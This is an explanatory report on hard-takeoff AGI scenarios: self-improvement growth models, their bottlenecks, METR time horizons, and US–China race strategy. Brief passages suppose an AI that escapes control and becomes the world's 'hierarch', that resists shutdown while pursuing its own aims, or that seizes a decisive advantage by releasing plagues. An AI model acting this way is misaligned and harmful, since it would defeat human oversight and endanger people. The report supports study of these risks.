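# Hard-takeoff AGI scenarios and their consequences for military and economic competition

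## What is a hard takeoff, and how did it become a question of strategy?

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical period of about a year or less in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human ability to far beyond that of any human. In a soft takeoff, this takes many years. Mathematicians and philosophers were the first to speculate about the idea. Defence analysts and legislators, mostly American, took it up in the 2020s because a state or company that entered a hard takeoff a few months before its rivals might gain a military and economic lead that nobody could close.

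A takeoff runs from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most or all cognitive tasks about as well as capable humans, to superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Neither term is precisely defined. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Kreps, Brundage and colleagues each used their own definition of AGI, and most of them agreed only on a broad range of tasks, human-level performance or better, and some autonomy. Because AI is strong at some tasks and weak at others, observers using different definitions could date the arrival of AGI years apart, and then disagree about whether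 the same progress was a hard takeoff or a soft one.

Recursive self-improvement would carry AI across the gap. It is a loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. An intelligence explosion is the accelerating growth in capability that the loop might cause, but the loop can happen without it. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement" to include cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. By that definition, recursive self-improvement is already happening. Ord's examples include AI that found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and helped to write the code of new AI systems.

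### Good's argument and Bostrom's three speeds

The British mathematician I. J. Good named the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It would design better machines than people can, those machines would design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concludes, in an extract quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make." Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the mechanism to a 1959 paper by Good and notes that Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and take control.

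Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he left an assumption unstated. Better designers produce accelerating progress only if the remaining problems don't get harder faster than the designers get better. He also didn't say how long the explosion would take, and his argument is consistent with either a week or a century.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, tried to fill both gaps in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a reading group's guide to the book, sets out his reasoning. Bostrom takes the speed of improvement to equal "optimization power", the effort going into making a system smarter, divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making it smarter. He expects effort to rise once AI reaches human level, because success attracts money. He expects it to rise faster still after "crossover", the point beyond which the system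 supplies most of the effort to improve itself.

The guide illustrates how far an ordinary company is from crossover. Suppose Google makes web search 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches. The company saves 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvement arrives only about 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback would be stronger if Google's products did most of its employees' work, since making those products 10% faster would then speed up the company's own work by almost 10%.

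Bostrom then sorted takeoffs by duration. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but could not rule out a slow one. The guide's author did not think the argument held, and a comment beneath the guide gives a reason: projects often attract new interest and money without coming to rival the rest of the world in producing what they need.

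On Bostrom's scale, a six-month takeoff is moderate, but strategists would call it fast because they use the word more loosely, to mean months. They probably do so partly because the extreme version was hard to defend. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, dismisses a jump from subhuman to superhuman ability in days or hours as "simply absurd", since science and engineering do not work on such timescales. The looser usage also changes the strategic problem, because rivals could do nothing about a takeoff that lasted an afternoon but would have time over several months to notice, spy, copy, threaten or attack. Their procurement systems and treaty negotiations may still be far too slow to keep up.

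The vocabulary reflects an older dispute about whether a takeoff would be sudden and local or gradual and shared. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, expected a single project to pull away from everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. They debated this at length in the "Foom Debate", which included a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Yudkowsky's later *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* starts from Good's paragraph and treats the returns on improving intelligence as an open problem. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, holds a position between the two. A table in *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, on Issa Rice's wiki, lists Yudkowsky as expecting an intelligence explosion, a sudden jump by one project and lasting dominance for that project. It lists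 Christiano as expecting the explosion but not the jump or the dominance, and Hanson as expecting neither jump nor dominance, and probably no explosion. Strategists now disagree about the same issue. RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that MAIM, a proposal for deterrence by mutual sabotage, assumes a sudden transition, and sketches a strategy for one that comes in many drawn-out and uneven steps.

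### From a lead to a decisive advantage

Governments care about takeoff speed because it could change the balance of power between them. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought a slow takeoff was more likely to preserve many powers in something close to the existing balance, since developers would license out copies and competitors would have time to catch up. Bostrom calls the opposite outcome a decisive strategic advantage, a position "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", in the definition that Kaj Sotala (2016) quotes in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*. For states and firms, this means a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. A first-mover advantage is only the extra benefit of reaching AGI before a rival, which could be modest and could fade.

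A hard takeoff delivers a decisive advantage to a state or firm only through a chain of four links:

- The self-improvement loop has to run fast.
- The leader's margin has to grow as the loop runs, instead of leaking away through espionage or imitation.
- The leader has to convert better AI into power over other people, whether through weapons, industry or money, before they can respond.
- The leader has to keep control of the system.

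A fast loop might enlarge a lead even if the rival stays the same number of months behind. If a rival is six months behind and capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. Ord has this effect in mind when he warns that recursive self-improvement would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. But this calculation assumes that the rival stays six months behind, and that a 64-fold lead on some measure of capability gives a comparable advantage outside the laboratory.

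Christiano doubted that a lead in AI would easily convert into power. In the comments under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), readers discussed what a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to outcompete the world. He noted that even a thousandfold gain in productivity would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He agreed that very fast change could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but short of that he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Other readers disagreed about whether the American atomic monopoly of 1945 was a decisive advantage. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and replenishing its stock of bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to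 Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it.

Rendall and colleagues accept that a state with superintelligence might turn the anarchy of international relations into a hierarchy with itself at the top. They add that if the superintelligence escapes human control, it "might itself become the hierarch".

Because all four links have to hold, moderate doubts about each one compound. Someone who gives each link a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 24%. At 90% for each link, the chain gets about 66%. These percentages are invented, but they show how two people who differ only mildly about each link can end up far apart on the conclusion.

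Sotala, by contrast, argues that a hard takeoff would be enough for a decisive advantage but isn't necessary for one. Suppose an AI becomes better at biological attack than humanity is at biological defence, but is only moderately good at logistics and production. It could release plagues, then use legally bought drone factories to build its own infrastructure. It needs only to be ahead in one field where attack is easier than defence, and able to rebuild afterwards. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, also sets a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to cause a catastrophe but not to rule.

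It is less clear how far this applies to rivalry between states. Sotala observes that nations generally avoid using engineered pandemics because the disease could easily spread back to their own populations, a risk that an AI without a body might not face. A narrow lead in a more selective weapon would be more useful to a government. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) argued from historical cases that slow progress might also give one side a decisive lead, but he later added a note saying the original argument "made a big mistake".

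### Why belief alone could be dangerous

States may act on this chain of reasoning long before anyone knows whether it holds. One mechanism is the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. A national AGI programme meant as a precaution could look to other states like a bid for dominance.

Nuclear powers deter one another largely through second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find the submarines and mobile launchers that this capability depends on. A state that expected to lose this protection might consider a preventive attack, which is launched before a rival poses an immediate threat, to stop it from growing stronger. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller stresses that such decisions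 depend on what leaders believe. A disarming first strike with the help of AGI may be technically unrealistic, but the fear that a rival is close to one could still start a war.

### How the idea reached Washington

American fear of losing to China in AI is older than official interest in takeoffs. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates the fear to 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal commission led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the US was not sufficiently prepared. It called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, more federal research money and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. A government could want all of these measures for any technology with wide military and commercial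 uses, even if it did not expect a takeoff.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, according to Transformer, policy circles took up three ideas: that AGI was close, that it would come abruptly in a "fast takeoff", and that the first to reach it would gain a "decisive strategic advantage" over everyone else. Given the existing U.S.-China rivalry, these ideas implied that the United States had to stop China from reaching AGI first. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made that case in a widely read 2024 essay. Later that year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. That comparison assumes AGI would shift power quickly. The Manhattan Project produced a weapon that an air force could use within weeks, but AGI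 might need years of adoption before it changed any balance of power.

RAND, a research organisation that has long advised the US government, had begun a Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023. Its leaders, Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, describe AI that matches or exceeds human abilities as "a technically credible possibility", and think that planning on any other assumption would leave the country without ideas if AGI did arrive. In February 2025 they published a list of five hard national security problems, which Jim Mitre took to a Senate subcommittee the next month. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked the senators what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model that could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of humans, at the touch of a button.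 These are the problems:

1. Wonder weapons: AGI might suddenly give its first owner a decisive capability, such as a cyberattack so complete that the victim cannot strike back in cyberspace.
2. Systemic shifts: as armed forces adopt AGI at scale, it might change the terms of military competition, for instance between forces that hide and forces that search for them.
3. Empowered nonexperts: AGI might coach people without training through the steps of making dangerous weapons, including malware.
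4. Artificial entities: AGI might become an actor in its own right, with aims that differ from its designers' and a reason to resist shutdown.
5. Instability: the pursuit of AGI might itself bring on a conflict, through arms build-ups, misperception or pre-emptive moves.

The list does not assume a hard takeoff. Wonder weapons fit that scenario well, but to explain systemic shifts Mitre draws nearly the opposite lesson from military history, that adopting a technology well has mattered more than making the breakthrough first. A government that fears wonder weapons will want to race for the breakthrough, while one that expects systemic shifts will spend more on training, procurement and reorganisation. Mitre has also warned, in remarks summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), that progress on one problem can make another worse. For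 example, a crash programme to get the wonder weapon first would probably add to instability and leave less time to ensure that the system stays under control.

China may not be racing towards AGI in the way Washington assumes. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive statement of its AI strategy, never refers to AGI or superintelligence, and that the five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, as a state-led AGI project would require. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked with the article's author on the research behind it, calls the race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could come true if enough people act on it. Published plans are limited evidence, since a government might keep an AGI programme secret or start one in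 response to an American project. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, say they are pursuing AGI, though with a fraction of the money that Western laboratories spend.

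## Could AI that improves AI produce explosive growth in capability?

I. J. Good assumed that AI would get better at designing AI faster than the design work got harder. Most recent attempts to test this assumption borrow from the economics of human research, where each discovery makes later work more productive but leaves fewer easy discoveries to make.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the problem with a toy model. A fixed set of chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes eighteen, four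 researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

If the doublings instead take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1.1 months. If every later doubling followed the same pattern, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Growth accelerates when each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before, and slows when it takes more. Eth and Davidson call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion, because the chips stay the same and only the algorithms, data and training methods improve. Most recent research concerns this version, since new chips and factories take much longer to build.

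### The growth equation

Let A stand for some measure of AI capability. The usual starting point is

dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the speed at which capability rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent r sets how strongly present capability feeds back into that speed. Under this equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the doubling before it, which gives three cases:

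- If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. With r = 0, capability rises in a straight line. With r = ½ it eventually rises with the square of time, and each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last.
- If r equals 1, every doubling takes equally long. This is exponential growth, A = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level.
- If r is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last, and the curve has a vertical asymptote at time A₀^(1−r)/(k(r−1)). With r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes a year, the whole infinite series is over in two.

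Mathematicians call such an asymptote a singularity. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to go to infinity. The claim is only that the curve might fit well over a large range of capabilities before growth runs into some limit.

### Where the exponent comes from

The economist Charles Jones published a model of research in 1995, now known as semi-endogenous growth theory, that many authors have adapted to AI:

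dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the speed of progress. The exponent β stands for ideas getting harder to find. A has an exponent of 1−β, which is below 1, so progress is slower than exponential if the number of researchers never changes. Jones attributed the steady growth of modern economies to a rising number of researchers.

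AI would make the number of researchers depend on the technology itself. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the computing power available to run it. The amount of AI labour is then L = CA, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this reduces to the first equation, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is explosive when r > 1, or equivalently when λ > β. This means the extra researchers must add more to progress, after accounting for duplicated work, than the growing difficulty takes away.

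Eth and Davidson use r for the ratio λ/β, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This ratio is also above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so both definitions of r put the threshold for an explosion in the same place. Here, r still means the growth exponent, and λ/β is called the returns ratio.

The returns ratio (λ/β) determines whether growth explodes, but a study that reports only this ratio leaves the speed partly open. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 2 and each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the ratio is still 2, but each doubling takes 84% as long as the last.

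Even below the threshold, a takeoff might be fast. Forethought calculates what would happen if AI took over all AI research when software was doubling every month, ignoring duplicated effort. With a returns ratio of 0.7, the following doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software still becomes about 30 times better in under a year. With a ratio of 3, the following doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the same gain takes about ten weeks. Nobody knows whether a 30-fold improvement is enough to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, but if it is, both cases are hard takeoffs.

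### Growth without an asymptote

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, anything faster than an exponential has an asymptote. Ord shows that this is a quirk of the formula. Suppose instead that

dA/dt = A log A

If capability, A, grows at a rate proportional to A log A, its percentage growth rate rises with the logarithm of A. Capability then eventually outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date. If A goes from 10 to 100 in some period, it goes from 100 to 10,000 in the next period of the same length, and then from 10,000 to 100 million. The general test for an asymptote is to add up the time needed for each small gain in A, all the way to infinity. The total is infinite for A log A but finite for A², so only A² produces an asymptote. Ord thinks A log A growth could arise if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of colleagues grew, but he concedes that a little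 duplicated effort could easily push growth out of this narrow zone.

His other result matters more for real laboratories. Differential equations treat improvement as continuous, but developers have to design, train and test each AI system before it can help build its successor. The time this takes is the generation time. Capability can become infinite by a given date only if infinitely many generations fit in before then, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough that all the generations together take a finite time. The gain per generation matters little and can even shrink, as long as the gains add up without limit.

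Suppose the first generation takes 12 months, each later one takes half as long as the one before, and every generation doubles capability. The table compares this with a case in which every generation takes at least one month.

| Generation | Capability at the end | Finished in month, no floor | Finished in month, one-month floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2× | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4× | 18 | 18 |
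| 3 | 8× | 21 | 21 |
| 4 | 16× | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 32× | 23.25 | 23.5 |
| 6 | 64× | 23.63 | 24.5 |
| 10 | 1,024× | 23.98 | 28.5 |

Without a floor on the time between generations, the series 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … adds up to 24 months, and capability would grow without limit as that date approached. With the one-month floor, growth becomes exponential. Capability doubles every month, so it still rises 4,096-fold in the year after the fourth generation. A six-month floor would slow growth much more, because it would allow only two generations a year. A thousandfold gain in a year would then require each system to be about 32 times as capable as its predecessor.

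Generation times can also shrink toward zero too slowly to add up to a finite total. If successive generations take 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months (12 divided by 1, 2, 3 and so on), ten generations take 35 months, a hundred take 62 and a thousand take 90, and the total keeps growing without limit.

Ord finds it very unlikely that the time between AI generations can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines might take decades, and better pretraining, the long first phase of training, takes months. An AI system can redesign its own scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps, in seconds, but the gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. Ord sketches an explosion that begins with exponential growth at human speed, accelerates as AI takes over the work, settles into a much faster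 exponential, and finally levels off.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives a similar limit in a different way. He defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. It is the research productivity that an improvement feeds back into the loop, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, a small gain grows from one development cycle to the next. More money and computing power speed up progress, but even unlimited amounts cannot raise the gain's growth rate above the logarithm of the reproduction number divided by the length of the cycle. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, a small gain can double at most once every six months. A laboratory could therefore progress very quickly with a reproduction number below 1, or pass 1 before anyone noticed an acceleration.

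### What the measurements suggest

Researchers can estimate the returns ratio before AI does all the research by using data from human research. If software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, the ratio is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Forethought gives a crude example from algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm improved by about 28% a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which implies a ratio of about 4.

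The economist Karthik Tadepalli made one of the newest estimates. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, measures mainly how much computing power it takes to run a model at a fixed level of performance, since this decides how many AI researchers a set of chips can support. Efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold, for a ratio of 1.07. He compares this with earlier estimates by Erdil and colleagues (2024), Ho and Whitfill (2025) and Davidson and Houlden (2025):

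| Source | Field | Central estimate | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | AI models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought | Several fields | None | 1–4 |

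Most of the central estimates are above 1, and most of the ranges include 1. The estimate for language models, the most relevant field, is the most favorable to an explosion. But all of these estimates cover a period in which computing power was also growing fast. If new chips contributed to better algorithms, the ratios overstate the researchers' contribution. Forethought lowers its best guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a scenario in which the chips stay fixed.

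Tadepalli also disputes the idea that efficiency alone could drive the loop. In the standard model, enough researchers can make up for any lack of ability. He points out that by this logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. So he separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough, though AI never has to take over every task.

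He estimates capability from time horizons, the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. He combines their growth with the spread of task lengths in the same tests, and calculates that every doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs humans. On this measure, capability has a returns ratio of 3.45, well above the threshold, but the range is 0.60 to 8.22. The calculation assumes that a task's length is a good measure of its difficulty. Some short research tasks require rare judgement, so the true ratio could be lower.

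Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges in the published evidence. Both ratios were above 1 in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and his model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments. A more robust finding is that the efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

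Better data would narrow this range but might not settle the question. Ord points out that whether growth has an asymptote depends on how the loop behaves at every level of capability, so a returns ratio measured over a few years can't confirm or rule one out. Behaviour near the threshold is also extremely sensitive to small differences, and the measurements are rough.

### Experiments and scarce computing power

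AI systems that do research need chips both to run and to test their ideas. If the number of experiments they can run is what limits progress, a million more of these systems would spend most of their time waiting to test their ideas.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) model research as a combination of thinking and computing power. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, thinking can readily replace experiments, and an explosion requires the familiar condition that λ is greater than β. If it equals 1, the condition is stricter, because λ is multiplied by the share of research that comes from thinking. With λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and a thinking share of one half, 0.6 falls to 0.3, which is below β, so there is no explosion. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires a negative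 β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. A constant number of human researchers could then already produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers' labour from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If the companies responded by shifting heavily towards computing, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. This approach gave an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1. But frontier models also grew, so a realistic experiment needed more computing power each year. When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models, the elasticity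 was about zero, which would mean that more thinking adds almost nothing without more experiments.

The data can't show which of the two estimates is right. Companies do not publish how much computing power they devote to research, so Whitfill and Wu took a figure reported for OpenAI in 2024, one third of the amount used for training, and applied it to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate also has a problem, because if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not have changed the answer.

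Forethought replies that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed set of chips can run more of them. AI researchers could also design experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the result is clear. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Whitfill and Wu would answer the first point that more efficient software also makes the frontier model bigger in effective terms, so the number of experiments that can be run at that scale stays the same. Which side is right depends largely on how well lessons from small models carry over to large ones. They have carried over well for smooth quantities such as a model's average error in predicting text, but it is less clear that they would for a new ability that appears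 only in large models.

A wider feedback loop, in which AI also improves chips and other technologies, could loosen the constraint. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors that make one another more productive, while rising output pays for more research. In a simple simulation with fully automated software research and only 5% automation elsewhere, growth reaches a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. A six-year path is explosive by the standards of economic history but is not itself a hard takeoff, although growth would be extremely fast near the end.

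### Work that has to happen in order

Even with plenty of chips, some research steps have to happen in sequence. Jones's equation allows arbitrarily fast progress given enough researchers, because λ stays constant as their number grows. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and then try again. Training runs have the same problem, since many of their calculations need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at the same time but don't make any single run shorter.

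He therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at one time, and asks how fast better tools would raise it. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the AI workforce, the standard result still holds. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology, growth still explodes, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research might raise the growth rate once without starting an endless acceleration.

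AI researchers would probably be easier to coordinate than humans, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share all their records. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal when AI first takes over research, though the increase would still be finite. Hardly anyone has measured how the ceiling changes. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and seeing when extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

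### Training runs and harder ideas

Training a frontier model can take months, and this looks like the floor on generation time that Ord describes. Forethought responds that developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, they could cut each run to a third of its length and still put ten times as much effective computing power into the next model. They could also improve a model without retraining it from scratch. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion without preventing it. That seems right if the explosion is a fast exponential but wrong if it is an asymptote, because Ord's theorem rules out an asymptote if generation time has any floor, however low. For rival states, what matters most is whether the floor is nearer to two weeks or to six months.

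The equations already account for ideas getting harder to find, through β. AI developers have used up some easy gains, such as deleting duplicated text from training data. Whether β stays constant is disputed. It could rise sharply once chips stop improving, because each new scale of computing has given researchers new algorithms to discover, and a software explosion on fixed chips would end that. Returns must also fall to zero when software reaches the best performance a given set of chips allows.

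Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect this limit to lie just above human ability. Humans were only the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science, and the first AI systems able to automate AI research will probably have used far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up. This comparison suggests that AI systems could learn more efficiently, but it doesn't show that AI researchers could find the better methods within a year.

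The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He considers it an extraordinary claim that machine intelligence will undergo sustained, accelerating growth, and thinks it needs correspondingly strong evidence. He gives three reasons for doubt: new ideas become harder to find, the slowest part of any fast process tends to hold it back, and computing has physical limits. He also argues that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear improvement in tasks such as playing chess.

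The last argument depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithms, as Ord explains. A steady rise in ratings is therefore exponential growth on the underlying measure, in which a player twice as strong has odds of two to one. So the record alone can't show that returns are poor. Growth that is faster than exponential on one scale may not be faster than exponential on another, though an asymptote would survive the change of scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm.

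Ord's point about measures also weakens the enthusiasts' case. The A in these models usually stands for efficiency, so they describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, which may not help much where nobody can check answers automatically. A system's time horizon could even become infinite if it made no mistakes on a narrow set of tasks, while it still lacked creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

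Thorstad's demand for evidence is fair, and returns ratios that range from below 1 to above 1 are not enough evidence for a long, accelerating explosion. But a hard takeoff requires much less. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the progress curve, a decade of progress would take one year.

### How large an explosion could be

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, also at Forethought, have tried to quantify a software explosion that eventually runs out. Their estimate combines the initial speed-up when AI takes over research, the returns ratio, and the distance to the limits of what software can do on fixed chips. They think it about 60% likely that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about 20% likely that more than ten years would. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, from chips and software together.

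*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that training GPT-4 took between 100,000 and a million times as much effective computing power as training GPT-2, counting better algorithms as well as more chips. About four years separated the barely coherent GPT-2 from the fluent GPT-4. Three years of progress would be a somewhat smaller step, but it would start from AI that could already do a researcher's job.

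The distance to the limits is the weakest part of the estimate. Davidson based that distance on interviews about how far software might improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain, and calls the results especially speculative. Some readers argued that the range should be much wider, which would make a very large explosion more likely.

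## How soon could it happen, and what do the forecasts rest on?

Forecasts of a hard takeoff usually begin with a date for the automation of AI research, called a timeline, because people limit the speed of self-improvement while they do most of the work. A short timeline does not imply a fast takeoff. AI could automate research next year and then improve only steadily, or automate it in 2045 and then improve very quickly within months. In 2026, prominent forecasts of advanced AI differed by about twenty years. Forecasts of earlier dates rest mainly on tests of the length of tasks AI can complete, and on evidence from inside AI companies about the pace of their own research.

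### How METR measures a time horizon

In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures it. METR pays professionals, who average about five years' experience, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent makes six attempts at each task. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating.

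METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. It has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, p is one half. Requiring higher reliability greatly shortens the tasks a system can handle. If b is 1 and h is 27 hours, the system would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human 6.75 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks that take about 16 minutes.

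The 27 hours in a 27-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks close to that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's human times are for people who are new to the project, as a freelance contractor would be, and an employee who knew the code could often finish sooner.

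In its newest results, published on November 20, 2026, METR found that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and usually matched or beat the skilled humans METR had tested on coding and optimisation.

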